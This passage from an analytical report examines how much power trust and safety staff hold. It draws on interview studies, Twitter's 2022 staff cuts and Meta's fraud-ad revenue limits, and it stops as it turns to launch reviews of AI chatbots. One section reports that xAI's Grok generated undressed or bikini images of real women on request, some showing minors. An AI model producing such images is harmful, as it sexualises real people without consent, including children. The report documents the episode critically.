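Several groups of researchers have asked safety staff how much they can change, and the answers are similar. The oldest answers come from Blackwell's study, which earlier sections cited on working conditions. Blackwell held six video workshops in June and July 2022 with 33 people. Of these, 18 had worked in the technology industry, and most of the others came from universities and non-profits. Participants listed the obstacles to good moderation, voted on which mattered most, and then redesigned the process as if money and technology were no constraint.

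Participants described companies that pursued "growth at all costs" and whose leaders preferred building new products to fixing known risks in existing ones. Three participants worked at Twitter at the time, and another, Del Harvey, had been its vice president for trust and safety. Elon Musk had announced his offer for the company but had not yet taken over, so the complaints cannot be a response to how he ran it.

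For *Trust and Safety*, a study from Amsterdam, Weigl and Bodó (2025) interviewed 19 people in jobs from moderator to executive, some of them outside platforms. They conclude that safety staff "lack the visibility, resources, and authority" to do their job meaningfully. By visibility they mean something close to what sociologists call facework, in which people come to trust an institution through the individuals who represent it. Few users could name anyone who works on safety at the services they use. That probably hurts the staff inside the company too, because nobody outside notices when they lose an argument.

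Shulruff and Menking interviewed 47 current and former safety professionals between June 2023 and July 2024, most of whom had been managers or directors at some point. The interviewees felt heavily responsible for what happened to users but had limited freedom to act on it. Other departments often saw them as a cost or as "blockers". Some had even less freedom because of where they worked. Seema, who described working in India, said that American offices made the decisions and that even when she stayed late, she could reach the people making them for only three or four hours a day.

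Moran and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 practitioners for *The End of Trust and Safety?* after the layoffs of 2022 and 2023 had made the field less secure. Jackson (2025), in *A Realist Perspective on Trust & Safety*, quotes a practitioner who suspected that companies were testing "how little moderation they can do" around elections. Another said that maximising shareholder value was almost a chief executive's only job. In *Trust and safety workers on why they're not speaking out*, several readers who wrote to the technology newsletter Platformer said they did not have the leverage to change their companies' positions, and some thought safety work succeeded largely because staff did not take their case to the press.

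All of this is what staff say about themselves. Blackwell recruited industry participants she already knew, partly to protect them, and her workshops opened by asking for obstacles, so participants were bound to name some. Shulruff and Menking found people at events and through referrals. In such a small profession, the same people could easily appear in more than one study, so five similar findings are weaker support than they look. The finding about approvals at large platforms is more solid because it concerns a procedure, and people are less likely to be wrong about whose approval they need than about why a decision went against them.

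Denyer Willis (2023), as summarised by Shulruff and Menking, observed a group of safety staff from several companies and interviewed 64 professionals, and concluded that these professionals mainly protect their companies. Shulruff and Menking disagree, because the people they interviewed most often said they wanted to protect users. Both could be right, since someone can take the job to protect users and still spend most of the week on whatever might embarrass the company. If so, safety staff have real influence when a harm threatens the company, and much less when it falls only on users.

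### Harm that did not happen

Nearly all the teams in the British study struggled to quantify the commercial return from their work. One leader told Deloitte that the company saw safety as a cost centre that should be as efficient as possible, whatever the effect on quality. The return is hard to measure for a statistical reason, which an invented example can show.

A messaging service wants to stop strangers from blackmailing teenagers with intimate pictures. Its safety team proposes a warning screen that appears before users message someone they don't know. The service tries the screen on a million users for a week and compares them with another million who don't see it. Users normally average 20 messages a week, with a standard deviation (a measure of how much users differ) of 40. With the screen, the average falls to 19.6.

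Chance alone would typically produce a gap between the two averages of about

40 × √(2 / 1,000,000) ≈ 0.06 messages.

The actual gap is 0.4, about seven times as large. After one week, it is clear that the service loses about 2% of its messages because of the screen.

The blackmail is much harder to measure. Suppose it normally happens to 10 users per million in a week, and the screen prevents 3 of those 10 cases. The expected counts are then 10 cases in the group without the screen and 7 in the group with it. But the difference between two counts this small typically varies by about √(10 + 7) ≈ 4 through chance alone, so the test can't distinguish this screen from one that does nothing.

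The service would need about 15 million users in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5% significance level. If only one victim in ten reports the blackmail, it would need about 150 million. A longer test would also help, but the product manager would see the lost messages every week while the safety team waited for evidence.

A team that makes it easier to report abuse will receive more reports, so a successful change can look like a rise in abuse. For common problems such as spam, a service can avoid this problem by checking a random sample of what users see. But blackmail is so rare that a random sample of any practical size would probably contain none.

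In a meeting about the warning screen, the product manager has a precise figure for the loss, and the safety team has an estimate of the benefit that might be zero. If whoever wants to slow the product down has to prove the benefit, the safety team will lose, even though it is right. The outcome might change if someone compared the loss and the benefit directly. The screen stops 400,000 messages and prevents three cases of blackmail, which is about 133,000 messages per case. Most people would readily accept that trade. But the figure of three has to come from evidence outside the test, such as interviews with victims or a close study of how past blackmailers made contact, and the executive has to be willing to accept that evidence.

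Some companies decide in advance how much income they are willing to lose to safety work. Meta set such a limit for its fraud team, according to internal documents reported by Reuters and discussed in the next section. With a fixed limit, a company can settle arguments about lost income without estimating the harm.

In the British study, 88% of companies said their investment in safety technology was rising. But new regulation was a large part of the reason, and a bigger budget for tools does not give a team the authority to delay a product.

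### Does safety pay for itself?

Some safety staff think the dispute rests on a mistake, because safety makes money. One of Moran's interviewees called it "a profit enabler", and another pointed out that Coca-Cola won't advertise next to a white supremacist post. The legal scholar Kate Klonick lists economic viability among the reasons platforms began moderating, since users leave a service that ignores their norms. If they are right, a safety team could win arguments by appealing to profit, as other teams do.

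Jackson doubts it, citing X (formerly Twitter) and Meta. After Musk cut X's safety teams and made the site friendlier to the far right, users and advertisers left and revenue fell. But by July 2025 there was some evidence that advertisers were returning, and rivals such as Threads and Bluesky had not displaced X. Meta loosened its hate speech rules in January 2025, and its share price then reached a record high.

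Neither example is a clean test, because much else changed at Twitter besides its safety staff, and investors in Meta were thinking about artificial intelligence and advertising sales at least as much as about hate speech. The early fall in X's revenue supports the interviewee's point about Coca-Cola, but it did not restore the safety staff's influence. An argument from profit only helps a team if its boss is unwilling to accept the loss, and Musk was willing.

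Protecting some people may also be more profitable than protecting others. In *Trust and Safety's Blindspots*, Del Campo and Álvarez Ugarte (2025) argue from a Latin American perspective that platforms banned far more speech than the law required because this suited advertisers and mainstream users, and that people with unpopular opinions suffered for it. They want safety teams to commit to human rights standards, including freedom of expression, even where that is bad for business. A team that argues only from revenue will find it easy to remove a post that embarrasses an advertiser, but will struggle to get money for work in a language in which the company sells few adverts, however much harm is happening there.

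### Twitter after October 2022

A vice president at a large platform told Deloitte that their first chief executive had been engaged in trust and safety and the second "not at all", and that this made a big difference inside the company. Twitter's staff went through a similar change much more abruptly.

Anika Collier Navaroli, who had worked on free expression policy at Twitter, wrote in the Columbia Journalism Review that such jobs had put her in a position of immense power. Safety departments wrote the rules for millions of people's conversations. But she also wrote that part of their work was trying to "convince other departments" not to build certain products. Even before the takeover, the department had authority over the rules but had to rely on persuasion for much else.

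Musk completed the purchase at the end of October 2022. Within days, Bloomberg reported that Twitter had cut off most trust and safety employees from the internal tools they used to penalise accounts. Yoel Roth, then head of trust and safety, replied publicly that any company would do this during a change of ownership to reduce the risk of sabotage by insiders, and that Twitter was still enforcing its rules. His explanation is plausible, but the restriction showed that management could quickly withdraw the staff's power over accounts. After resigning in November, Roth wrote in the New York Times that a company whose owner sets its rules by edict has little need for a trust and safety department.

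In October Musk promised that a new moderation council would meet before any banned account was restored. In November he instead ran a poll on his own account and announced an amnesty.

The most reliable figures on the staff cuts come from X. Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, used its legal powers to demand them and published them in January 2024. Value the Markets' *X Corp. has slashed 30% of trust and safety staff* gives the head counts for the day before the purchase and for 31 May 2023.

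| Staff worldwide | Before the purchase | 31 May 2023 | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All trust and safety, including contractors | 4,062 | 2,849 | −30% |
| Trust and safety engineers | 279 | 55 | −80% |
| Moderators employed by the company | 107 | 51 | −52% |
| Moderators on contract | 2,613 | 2,305 | −12% |

The regulator's summary, the eSafety Commissioner's *Report reveals the extent of deep cuts to safety staff*, rounds the overall cut up to a third. Which people left matters more than the total. Before the purchase, there was one safety engineer for every 15 safety staff, and seven months later there was one for every 52. Contract moderators went from 64% of the workforce to 81%. X kept most of the people who judge individual posts but lost most of those who could change how the software chose the posts. ZDNET's *Australia slams Twitter (now X) for 80% cut in trust and safety*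 reported that public policy staff fell by 78%.

X said it had no full-time staff working only on hateful conduct. According to DT Next's *Australia slams Musk's X for massive cuts in trust, safety teams*, it said that "a broader cross-functional team has this in scope" and works on policies about toxicity in general. That could be a sensible arrangement, since hateful posts often break other rules too. The South China Morning Post's *Elon Musk's X tells watchdog it has shed 1,000 'safety' staff* notes that Julie Inman Grant, the commissioner, once worked for Twitter. She called the changes a "perfect storm", which is her opinion, but X supplied the numbers.

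X also told the regulator that it had reinstated 6,103 banned accounts between November 2022 and May 2023, including 194 it had suspended for hateful conduct. Blackwell gives a similar figure without naming a country, but The Guardian's *X reinstated 6,103 banned accounts in Australia* says it covers Australia alone, so the worldwide total must be higher. The Guardian also reports that X did not place the returning accounts under extra scrutiny. Blackwell cites research in which the average proportion of hate speech on the platform quadrupled in the weeks after the takeover. So much changed at once that it is hard to say how much of the increase came from the staff cuts, the returning users, or people testing what the new owner would allow.

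In December 2022 Musk gave a group of writers access to internal documents, which they published as the Twitter Files. He presented the release as a way to show the public how the old management had suppressed speech. The material included the name, picture and old work messages of Navaroli, who had already given evidence to the congressional committee investigating the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021. She writes that safety workers received death and rape threats and that some had to flee their homes. They had worried about hackers and bitter colleagues, she says, but no one had expected this from an employer. Some people she had already interviewed for her research then changed their minds about appearing in her article. The article draws on six interviews with Black safety workers, which she does not present as a representative sample, but the withdrawals suggest that others in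 the field took the episode and the layoffs around it as a warning.

Under Twitter's old management, safety staff could do a great deal to help the people they protected, but only for as long as the people above them wanted them to. Nothing obliged Musk, the new owner, to hear their objections, answer them in writing or keep the objectors in their jobs. That is true whether or not his new rules were better. A defender of Musk could say that he thought the old rules too strict and that an owner is entitled to change them. Del Campo and Álvarez Ugarte also think that platforms removed too much.

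Twitter was unusual in this only for its speed. Jackson recalls that in 2020 Mark Zuckerberg told Donald Trump "I have a staff problem", because Facebook employees wanted the company to act on one of Trump's posts. Two years later the company had let many of those employees go. Platformer's *Is anyone left to defend trust and safety?* (2025) describes repeated layoffs at Meta, Google and Microsoft, and the withdrawal of policies that safety staff had built. Tech Policy Press' *Is Trust & Safety Dead or Just Evolving?* offers a good explanation: social pressure and the threat of regulation had helped bring about many of the field's achievements over fifteen years. Safety staff's authority came from this outside pressure, so they had little of their own when political pressure began to favour less moderation.

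### Grok

In March 2025 Musk's AI company, xAI, took over X. xAI's chatbot, Grok, answers users on X and can edit pictures. Around the turn of 2026, users began asking Grok to undress women in ordinary photographs or put them in bikinis, and it often did so in public replies. Some of the images showed minors.

CNN reported in January 2026 that xAI's safety team, already small compared with its competitors' teams, had lost several people in the previous weeks. Citing an unnamed source, it also reported that Musk had complained to staff about restrictions on Grok's image generator. If that is accurate, anyone left on the team who wanted tighter limits would have been arguing against what they knew the owner wanted. X and Musk put the responsibility on users. X said that it removes illegal material and suspends the accounts responsible, and Musk said that users who made illegal images with Grok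 would face the same consequences as if they had uploaded them. X later said it had stopped the Grok account on its service from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing, a limit it could presumably have set before the release.

Ofcom and the European Commission both opened formal investigations that January, partly to establish whether X had properly assessed the risks before it released these features to the public. Opening an investigation does not mean a regulator has found wrongdoing.

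## Meta's fraud team and the limit on lost advertising revenue

Meta took in about $201 billion in 2025, nearly 98% of it from advertising, according to the annual report cited in Santa Clara County's *Complaint for Violations of the False Advertising Law* (2026). Some of its advertisers are fraudsters who sell goods that never arrive or use a celebrity's face to promote worthless investments. Meta employs staff to find these advertisers and remove their ads, but the company loses a paying customer when the staff succeed.

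In late 2025 Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters described how Meta handled this conflict. Their reporting, which also covered Meta's AI companions, won a Pulitzer Prize. The articles drew on internal documents that Meta's finance, lobbying, engineering and safety divisions wrote between 2021 and 2025, according to Reuters' *Meta is earning a fortune on a deluge of fraudulent ads*. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, said the documents "present a selective view that distorts Meta's approach to fraud and scams". In his published replies, he disputes Reuters' interpretation of the documents but doesn't call any of them fake. However, Reuters chose the passages, and readers usually see only a sentence or two of each document.

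### From a fraud score to a ban

Advertisers compete for space on Facebook and Instagram in an automated auction. Before the bidding, Meta's software estimates how likely each advertiser is to be committing fraud. According to the documents, Meta bans an advertiser only if the software is at least 95% certain. Since 2024, Meta has let suspected fraudsters who score below that keep advertising but has made them pay more to win an auction. Meta calls this a penalty bid.

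A simplified auction with invented numbers shows what the penalty does. Suppose the highest bidder wins and pays just enough to match the runner-up. An honest shop bids $10 for a thousand showings of its ad, and a suspected fraudster bids $15. Without a penalty, the suspect wins and pays $10. If Meta counts only 75% of a suspect's bid, the $15 bid counts as $11.25 and still wins, but the suspect pays $13.33 to match the shop. A suspect's bid of $12 would count as $9 and lose.

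In this example the penalty drives out the suspect who can't afford it and earns Meta more from the one who can. The fraudsters who stay are probably those who make the most from each victim.

BLB&G's *Santa Clara County Counsel Files Landmark Civil Prosecution* (2026), an announcement by a law firm representing the county against Meta, says the practice "both facilitates and monetizes deception". Stone told Reuters the aim was to make suspicious advertisers less competitive, and that tests in the following months showed fewer scam reports and slightly lower total ad revenue. If he is right about the revenue, Meta did not profit from penalty bids overall, though it may have earned more from each scam ad it still sold.

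Penalty bids also make the 95% threshold easier to defend. The threshold implies that a wrongful ban is 19 times as bad as leaving a fraudster alone only if Meta must either ban an advertiser or do nothing. Suppose a penalty prevents half the harm a fraudster would do, and does an honest business a tenth as much harm as a ban would. At 95% certainty, banning an advertiser instead of charging the penalty prevents, on average, another 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.475 of the harm a fraudster would do. It also adds 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045 of the harm of a wrongful ban. The harm prevented equals the harm added if a wrongful ban is about 10.6 times as bad as leaving a fraudster alone. That ratio is still high, and it depends on how well the penalty works.

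Meta also counted strikes. According to a 2024 document, a small advertiser had to be flagged for financial fraud at least eight times before Meta blocked it. Some bigger spenders, known as "High Value Accounts", could collect more than 500 strikes and stay active. Reuters does not explain how the strikes and the fraud score worked together. Accounts that run more ads will collect more mistaken flags, which might justify giving them a higher limit. But Meta could have allowed for this by counting strikes as a share of an account's ads, without favouring advertisers for spending more.

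Meta's written rules also did not cover many scams. When police in Singapore sent Meta 146 examples of scams, staff found that only 23% broke its policies. They wrote that the rest "violate the spirit of the policy, but not the letter". In April 2025 staff found $250,000 in crypto scam ads from an account claiming to belong to Canada's prime minister. One of them wrote, "Current policies would not flag this account!" Stone said Meta removed the ads for other reasons.

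### The revenue guardrail

Besides the 95% threshold for individual advertisers, Meta set a limit on the fraud team's work as a whole. According to a February 2025 document, the team that vetted questionable advertisers could not take actions that might cost Meta more than 0.15% of its total revenue in the first half of that year. Reuters calculated this as about $135 million of the $90 billion that Meta earned in those six months. The manager in charge wrote, "Let's be cautious," and added, "We have specific revenue guardrails." The manager noted that the allowance covered both scam ads and "benign" ads that the team blocked by mistake.

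In November 2024, Meta staff estimated that the company earned $3.5 billion every six months from scam ads that "present higher legal risk", such as those impersonating a brand or a public figure. The guardrail comes to about 4% of that. If Meta counted each blocked ad at its full price, the team could have stopped that share of this advertising before reaching the limit.

Meta loses less than the price of a blocked ad, because another bidder's ad takes its place. If a fraudster would have paid $10 and the next bidder pays $8, Meta loses $2. At these hypothetical prices, a guardrail based on net loss would let the team block $675 million of ads, or 19% of the $3.5 billion. Reuters doesn't report whether Meta counted the net loss or the full price of the blocked ads.

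Stone said the 0.15% figure came from a revenue projection document and was not a hard limit. Other numbers in the same reporting give his account some support. In 2025 Meta removed four fraudulent campaigns that had been bringing in $67 million a month. If all of that lost revenue counted, it would have used up the team's allowance in about two months. After a meeting with Mark Zuckerberg in October 2024, executives had also agreed to aim for a lower share of revenue from ads for scams, illegal gambling and banned products. Staff put that share at about 10.1% for 2024, and the target for the end of 2025 was 7.3%. Meta could hardly have planned a reduction of 2.8 percentage points under a strict 0.15% limit on all revenue lost to enforcement. It may have counted net losses, applied the limit to only one team's work, or been willing to exceed it.

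But even a soft limit affects what people do. An employee whose manager has just mentioned "specific revenue guardrails" will probably ask before doing anything expensive, so whoever grants exceptions makes the decision.

Some measures would have cost far more than the team's guardrail allowed. Meta estimated that verifying the identity of every advertiser would cost about $2 billion to set up and could cost up to 4.8% of its revenue, which is 32 times the guardrail. In Meta's own tests in markets where the law required verification, it immediately reduced scam ads by as much as 29%. Policy staff planned to announce worldwide verification in the first half of 2025 but postponed it, and the company later cancelled it. The leadership had changed its mind, according to a document that included no reason for the change.

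Meta instead chose what the documents call a "reactive only" approach and accepted universal verification only where lawmakers required it. Stone denied that Meta had tried to stall regulation. He called verification "not a silver bullet" and said 70% of Meta's revenue now came from advertisers it considered verified.

Meta also had staff search its public Ad Library for the words regulators were likely to use, and delete the scam ads they found. Stone said this wasn't misleading, because Meta removed the ads from its platforms as well. That is a fair answer for those ads, but the searches directed staff towards the scams regulators would see, which may not have been the ones that cost users the most.

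### What counts towards the limit

Suppose every suspected advertiser would pay Meta $10,000 over six months, and the guardrail counts all of it as lost revenue. The team can then ban 13,500 advertisers before reaching the $135 million limit. The number of frauds it stops depends on how certain it is that the advertisers it bans are fraudulent.

| Share of suspects who are frauds | Frauds stopped | Honest businesses banned | Revenue lost per fraud stopped |
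| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 98% | 13,230 | 270 | $10,204 |
| 88% | 11,880 | 1,620 | $11,364 |
| 60% | 8,100 | 5,400 | $16,667 |

Stopping a fraud uses up $10,000 of the guardrail's allowance, because Meta loses the fraudster's spending. Mistaken bans use up the allowance too, so doubtful cases use up more of it for each fraud stopped. A team that wants to stop as many frauds as possible will therefore start with the surest cases, and may reach the limit before it gets to the others.

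Some of that caution is welcome, since the last row of the table includes 5,400 honest businesses. Counting the fraudsters' money toward the limit is harder to justify. With a perfect classifier, the team would never ban an honest business, but it would still have to stop after banning 13,500 fraudsters.

A limit meant to protect honest advertisers could count only their lost spending. At 88% certainty, each ban would then use up an average of $1,200 of the limit, and the same $135 million would allow 112,500 bans, of which 99,000 would stop a fraud. The other 13,500 would remove honest businesses, so Meta might reasonably choose a lower limit. At any limit, though, the team could stop more frauds by making fewer mistakes, whereas greater accuracy helps the team very little under the rule the manager described.

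Neither version of the limit accounts for what victims lose. Stopping a scam that takes someone's savings uses up as much of the allowance as stopping a misleading ad for a cheap gadget, if both bring Meta the same income.

### The China team

China's government blocks Facebook and Instagram at home but lets Chinese companies advertise on them to people abroad. Meta earned $18.4 billion from those companies in 2024. Its staff calculated that about 19% of this came from ads for scams, illegal gambling, pornography and other banned content. They believed China was the source of roughly a quarter of all such ads worldwide. In April 2024 staff warned leaders of the company's safety operations that Meta needed "significant investment to reduce growing harm".

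Meta set up a team to deal with the problem, and banned ads fell from 19% to 9% of its sales in China in the second half of 2024. At that year's average sales, ten percentage points are worth about $920 million every six months. Before counting revenue from replacement ads, that is nearly seven times the limit on lost revenue that the vetting team received a few months later.

The team was then "asked to pause" its work following an "Integrity Strategy pivot and follow-up from Zuck", according to a late 2024 document that Reuters quotes. Reuters could not find out exactly what Zuckerberg did or what the pivot involved. Meta disbanded the team, began admitting new Chinese ad agencies again, and shelved other measures that had worked in tests. By mid-2025 banned ads made up about 16% of its China revenue.

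Stone said the team was always meant to be temporary and that Zuckerberg did not order its end. Stone said Zuckerberg had told the teams working on scams to "redouble efforts" worldwide, including in China. Stone also wrote on Threads that these teams had doubled their target for reducing scams (Lazarus, 2025, *Former Meta integrity chief says new report reveals ‘disappointing’ ad fraud epidemic*).

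These accounts could both be true, since a chief executive can ask for more effort everywhere and his subordinates can then close a team that works on one country. Stone's account is harder to reconcile with a February 2025 document in which managers gave up trying to bring Chinese ads to the same standard as ads from the rest of the world, and aimed only to "maintain the % of global harm". Stone said Meta did this to focus on the highest-risk harms to users worldwide. That might make sense if the staff could prevent more harm elsewhere, but Reuters' figures for China can't show whether they could.

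The team's departure does not explain the whole rise from 9% to 16%, because other things changed at the same time. In 2023 Meta had stopped verifying new Chinese agencies because of the "high harm" they caused, and after the pivot it resumed to "unlock" revenue. Staff soon found that half of the $240 million a year from the newly verified agencies came from ads that broke Meta's rules. They built a dashboard to track the agencies and met weekly to discuss the worst. Stone said Meta brought back the freeze in late 2024. The ads that broke the rules brought in $120 million a year, while seven percentage points of China revenue is about $1.3 billion a year. Unless these agencies grew a great deal in 2025, they explain only about a tenth of the rise.

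Meta's main evidence that its wider approach worked is that user reports of scam ads fell by 58% worldwide over 18 months. Reports could have fallen because there were fewer scams or because users had given up reporting them. In 2023, staff estimated that Meta ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of the roughly 100,000 valid reports it received each week from people whom fraudsters had messaged. For this reason, Platformer's *Meta has a scam problem* doubts that the fall is worth celebrating. It also notes that no platform publicly reports how common scams are on its service. Meta has at least a rough estimate, from a 2024 internal document, that it showed users 15 billion higher-risk scam ads a day. Publishing that number every year, along with the method, would be a better test than counting user reports.

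### Flagged ads that kept running

Meta sells most of its Chinese advertising through 11 large agencies, which recruit smaller agencies and advertisers. According to the documents, it gave ads from the large agencies protection known internally as "whitelisting" or "mistake prevention". When the software flagged one of these ads, Meta left it running until a person had checked it. If the reviewers were busy, the check could take days or never happen. According to one document, "the added time for secondary review is adequate for scammers to accomplish their objectives."

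In an early test, Horwitz placed ads without an agency, and Meta's software quickly shut them down. He then told smaller agencies, some of them listed in Meta's own partner directory, that he intended to break the rules, and bought ads through them. The ads promised a return of 10% a week and appeared to more than 20,000 people. An agency willing to place such ads was easy to find, but a test by one reporter with about $300 to spend doesn't show how often they got through.

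Human review, which people often propose as a safeguard against bad decisions by software, protected the advertiser here because the ad stayed online until the reviewer decided. Even a correct decision could come too late for everyone who had already seen the ad. If the ad had been offline during the review, the same reviewer would have stopped the scam before anyone saw it. Some American officials had asked for something similar in June 2025. *Attorney General Tong Leads Bipartisan Coalition Urging Meta to Protect Users* (Connecticut Attorney General's office, 2025), which announced a letter from 42 attorneys general to Meta, called for "meaningful human review" of investment ads before they ran.

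Honest advertisers need some protection, because a mistaken flag can cost a large shop a day's sales. But according to the documents, the fraud usually came from small and medium-sized businesses that the agencies recruited, not from the biggest Chinese advertisers, the retailers Shein and Temu. So Meta could have protected advertisers with a good record instead of everyone who bought through a large agency.

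In May 2025 staff examined a sample of 800 Chinese ad accounts that had run $28 million worth of rule-breaking ads in the previous month. More than three-quarters of that spending came from protected accounts. When one employee asked whether Meta would punish the agencies that controlled those accounts, a colleague said no, because "the revenue impact is too high".

The enforcement team proposed closing only the accounts that human reviewers had found to be running overwhelmingly banned ads. These accounts brought in $2.8 million a month from harmful ads, a tenth of the total. Before closing them, the safety staff wanted to confirm that colleagues responsible for advertising growth would not object. They also expected the advertisers to return through other accounts, and according to the document, "It's likely the revenue will return". Stone said that the numbers in the document were not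 final and that Meta removed many dozens of accounts.

The fraud staff already had the reviewers' findings but still thought the growth team might block them. Warning colleagues before closing a customer's account is normal, but in May 2025 the decision depended partly on whether the sales side objected. Rob Leathern, who once led Meta's business integrity work, told Lazarus that a platform can measure how often each agency's ads break the rules and "just fire your worst-performing customers". The decision would then depend on a published standard.

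### Lawsuits, regulators and Meta's changes

The reports led to several government lawsuits. The US Virgin Islands sued first. It wants penalties, an end to the allegedly unlawful practices and the surrender of improper profits, according to its Department of Justice's *V.I. Attorney General Files Lawsuit Against Meta to Protect Children* (2025). Hindustan Times' *Meta trouble?* reports that the complaint repeatedly cites Reuters. Stone referred to Meta's earlier statements that claims it had failed to protect consumers were baseless.

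Santa Clara County in California also sued Meta over scam ads in May 2026, a month after the Consumer Federation of America did. On 22 October, Rhode Island became the first US state to sue over the ads, as Engadget's *Rhode Island sues Meta over its approach to scam ads* notes. Mint's *Why has Rhode Island sued Meta over scam ads* reports that Meta called the state's suit "unfounded" and said it had removed more than 159 million scam ads over the past year.

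These suits don't yet add much independent evidence. According to Santa Clara County's complaint, its allegations rest on its lawyers' investigation and on public documents, and much of its account of Meta's decisions comes from Reuters. The county treats the 0.15% limit as settled company policy, which Stone disputes. Quartz (2026) highlights a more serious claim in the complaint, that Meta can let through more or fewer scam ads to "hit specific revenue targets". The county makes this claim "on information and belief", meaning it believes the claim but can't yet prove it. If the case forces Meta to hand over its records, they could show whether the limit was firm and who could grant exceptions.

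Courts have so far ruled mainly on whether the law allows such cases, and the rulings have come in private suits. Meta relies on Section 230, an American law that generally protects online services from liability for material that others post. In March 2026 a federal court in California let investors pursue Meta over ads for a stock scam because they alleged that the scammers had used Meta's generative AI tools, according to Bloomberg Government's *Meta Set to Face Fraudulent Pennystock Scam Advertisement Claims* (2026). The judge later dismissed their claims on a different ground, ruling that federal securities law barred them, according to TechCentral.ie's *Meta sued over crypto fraud*. Law360's *Meta Slips Suits Over Pump-And-Dump Scam Ads, For Now* puts investors' losses in the two cases dismissed on this ground at nearly $30 million. The TechCentral.ie article also covers a newer class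 action by three people who say they lost money to crypto scams.

In another case, people whose likenesses the scammers had used argued that Facebook's algorithms had spread the ads. The court held that Section 230 protects Meta against that claim, according to *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026), a post on Eric Goldman's blog. Two financial professionals whom scammers had impersonated sued Meta, and in August a judge called its arguments for dismissing the suit "very compelling", according to Law360's *Meta Nears Ax Of Suits Over Pump-And-Dump Facebook Ads*. MediaPost's *Facebook Users To Court* (2026) reports that other users were asking a federal appeals court to let their case continue. In another filing, quoted in MediaPost's *Meta Pushes Court To Toss Scam Ads Suit* (2026), Meta argued that its terms of service do not promise the "impossible task"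 of keeping every misleading ad from users.

None of these rulings decides whether the guardrail existed as Reuters described it, or whether such a limit would be legal. If other courts make the same distinction between spreading an ad and helping to create it, Meta will have more reason to restrict its AI tools for making ads than to lower the 95% threshold.

Regulators in Taiwan changed Meta's decisions more directly, by requiring it to verify all advertisers and threatening a fine of $180,000 for every unverified scam ad. According to Reuters, Meta staff calculated that the fines would exceed the company's profit there, and Meta complied. Taiwan's government says ads for investment scams fell by 96% after it tightened its rules, although it also took other measures, including its own system for scanning ads.

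But Meta's experiments also showed that its auction sent many of the blocked ads to users in other countries, so protecting users in Taiwan put users elsewhere at greater risk. Worldwide, Meta expected penalties of up to $1 billion. The November 2024 document concluded that the $3.5 billion Meta earned from higher-risk scam ads every six months would almost certainly exceed the cost of any settlement. The document also said that Meta's leadership had decided to act only in response to impending regulation. Stone denied that this was company policy.

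An estimate of $1 billion in penalties may now be too low. Mint reports that in October 2026 a New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion in a data privacy case, and that in August Meta agreed to pay nearly all US states up to $18 billion over claims that it designed its platforms to addict children. Neither case concerned scam ads, but a company that weighs scam revenue against possible penalties would have to consider them.

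In late 2025, the European Commission asked Meta for information about scam ads, and a Commission spokesman said there were "doubts about compliance". Poland has since asked the Commission to fine Meta €250 million, and Thailand planned to require identity checks for advertisers from 1 November 2026, according to Biometric Update's *Meta faces growing scrutiny over scam ads in US, Europe and Asia*.

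After Reuters asked about its agencies, Meta took down its directory of ad partners and said it was reviewing the programme. By October 2026 it had expanded advertiser verification and added warnings about suspicious friend requests and risky attempts to link a device to WhatsApp. None of the measures it listed in its reply to Rhode Island changes the 95% threshold or the guardrail.

Rhode Island has asked the court to appoint a receiver, auditor or monitor to oversee any changes it orders, according to ABC Color's *Estado de Rhode Island (EE.UU.) demanda a Meta por permitir anuncios engañosos* (2026). A monitor with access to the fraud scores could ask why Meta had let a particular group of advertisers continue. Fraud staff who thought a limit was wrong could also report it to someone outside Meta's management.

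### The four questions, for the fraud staff

Meta's fraud staff estimated how many scam ads users saw, how much money the ads brought in and where blocked ads went next. A reviewer at TikTok has no comparable information. Even so, Meta's staff often could not tell why the leadership had decided against them.

The fraud staff could also change the system, and the China team's results suggest that they were good at it. But they worked within a threshold, a revenue limit and special protections for some advertisers, which they apparently could not change alone. Their successes did not always last. The leadership withdrew the plan for worldwide verification without a recorded reason, and by mid-2025 the share of China revenue from banned ads had risen most of the way back to its earlier level.

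Reuters does not report that Meta punished anyone for objecting. Staff wrote bluntly about the company's failures. In 2025, one employee began circulating a weekly report on the "Scammiest Scammer", the advertiser with the most user complaints about scams, and colleagues praised the idea. Reuters checked five accounts named in one of these reports and found two still active more than six months later. Meta removed them when Reuters asked.

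Besides closing the China team, Meta had earlier laid off everyone who handled advertisers' complaints about misuse of their brands, according to a planning document for the first half of 2023. Stone said the company has since substantially increased the number of people working on scam ads. More staff could review flagged ads sooner, but if the revenue limit stayed the same, they would also reach it sooner.

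## Objections before a launch: Meta's AI companions and three decisions at OpenAI

Objecting to a product before its release should be easier than removing advertisers who already pay, because the company has no income from the product to lose yet and no users to disappoint. Staff can also focus on a specific decision, the launch approval, which allows the public release of a product or model, and on the reviews before it.

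### Who approves a launch

In a typical review, a product team describes what it wants to release and who will use it. Specialists in law, privacy, security and safety list the risks and request changes. The product team makes those changes or disputes them, and unresolved disputes go to a more senior manager. An executive usually makes the final decision.

A reviewer's influence depends heavily on whether a release has to wait for an unfinished review. If it does, the product team has a reason to negotiate; otherwise, the team can prolong the discussion until launch day without agreeing to any changes.

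OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets out how the company handles the most severe risks, such as help with making biological weapons. Under the April 2025 version, an internal advisory group recommends whether to release a model, and the chief executive or someone he designates decides. A board committee can also delay a release.

Chatbots are harder to review than most software. A reviewer can read the plan for a new messaging feature and work out most of what it will do. A chatbot may answer the same question differently on different days, so reviewers have to test it on samples of conversation and then argue about whether the samples resemble real use.

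### Romantic chatbots at Meta

In early 2024 Meta released AI companions, chatbots that play a character and keep the user company. New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, was already suing Meta over the sexual exploitation of children on Facebook and Instagram. He obtained internal messages about the chatbots through discovery, when each side in a lawsuit must hand over relevant records. A filing that quotes the messages became public on 26 January 2026. The fullest account is a Reuters report, published by DZRH News as *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026).

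The messages discuss whether adults could create a romantic companion portrayed as under 18 and, as a separate issue, whether real teenagers could have romantic or sexual conversations with a chatbot.

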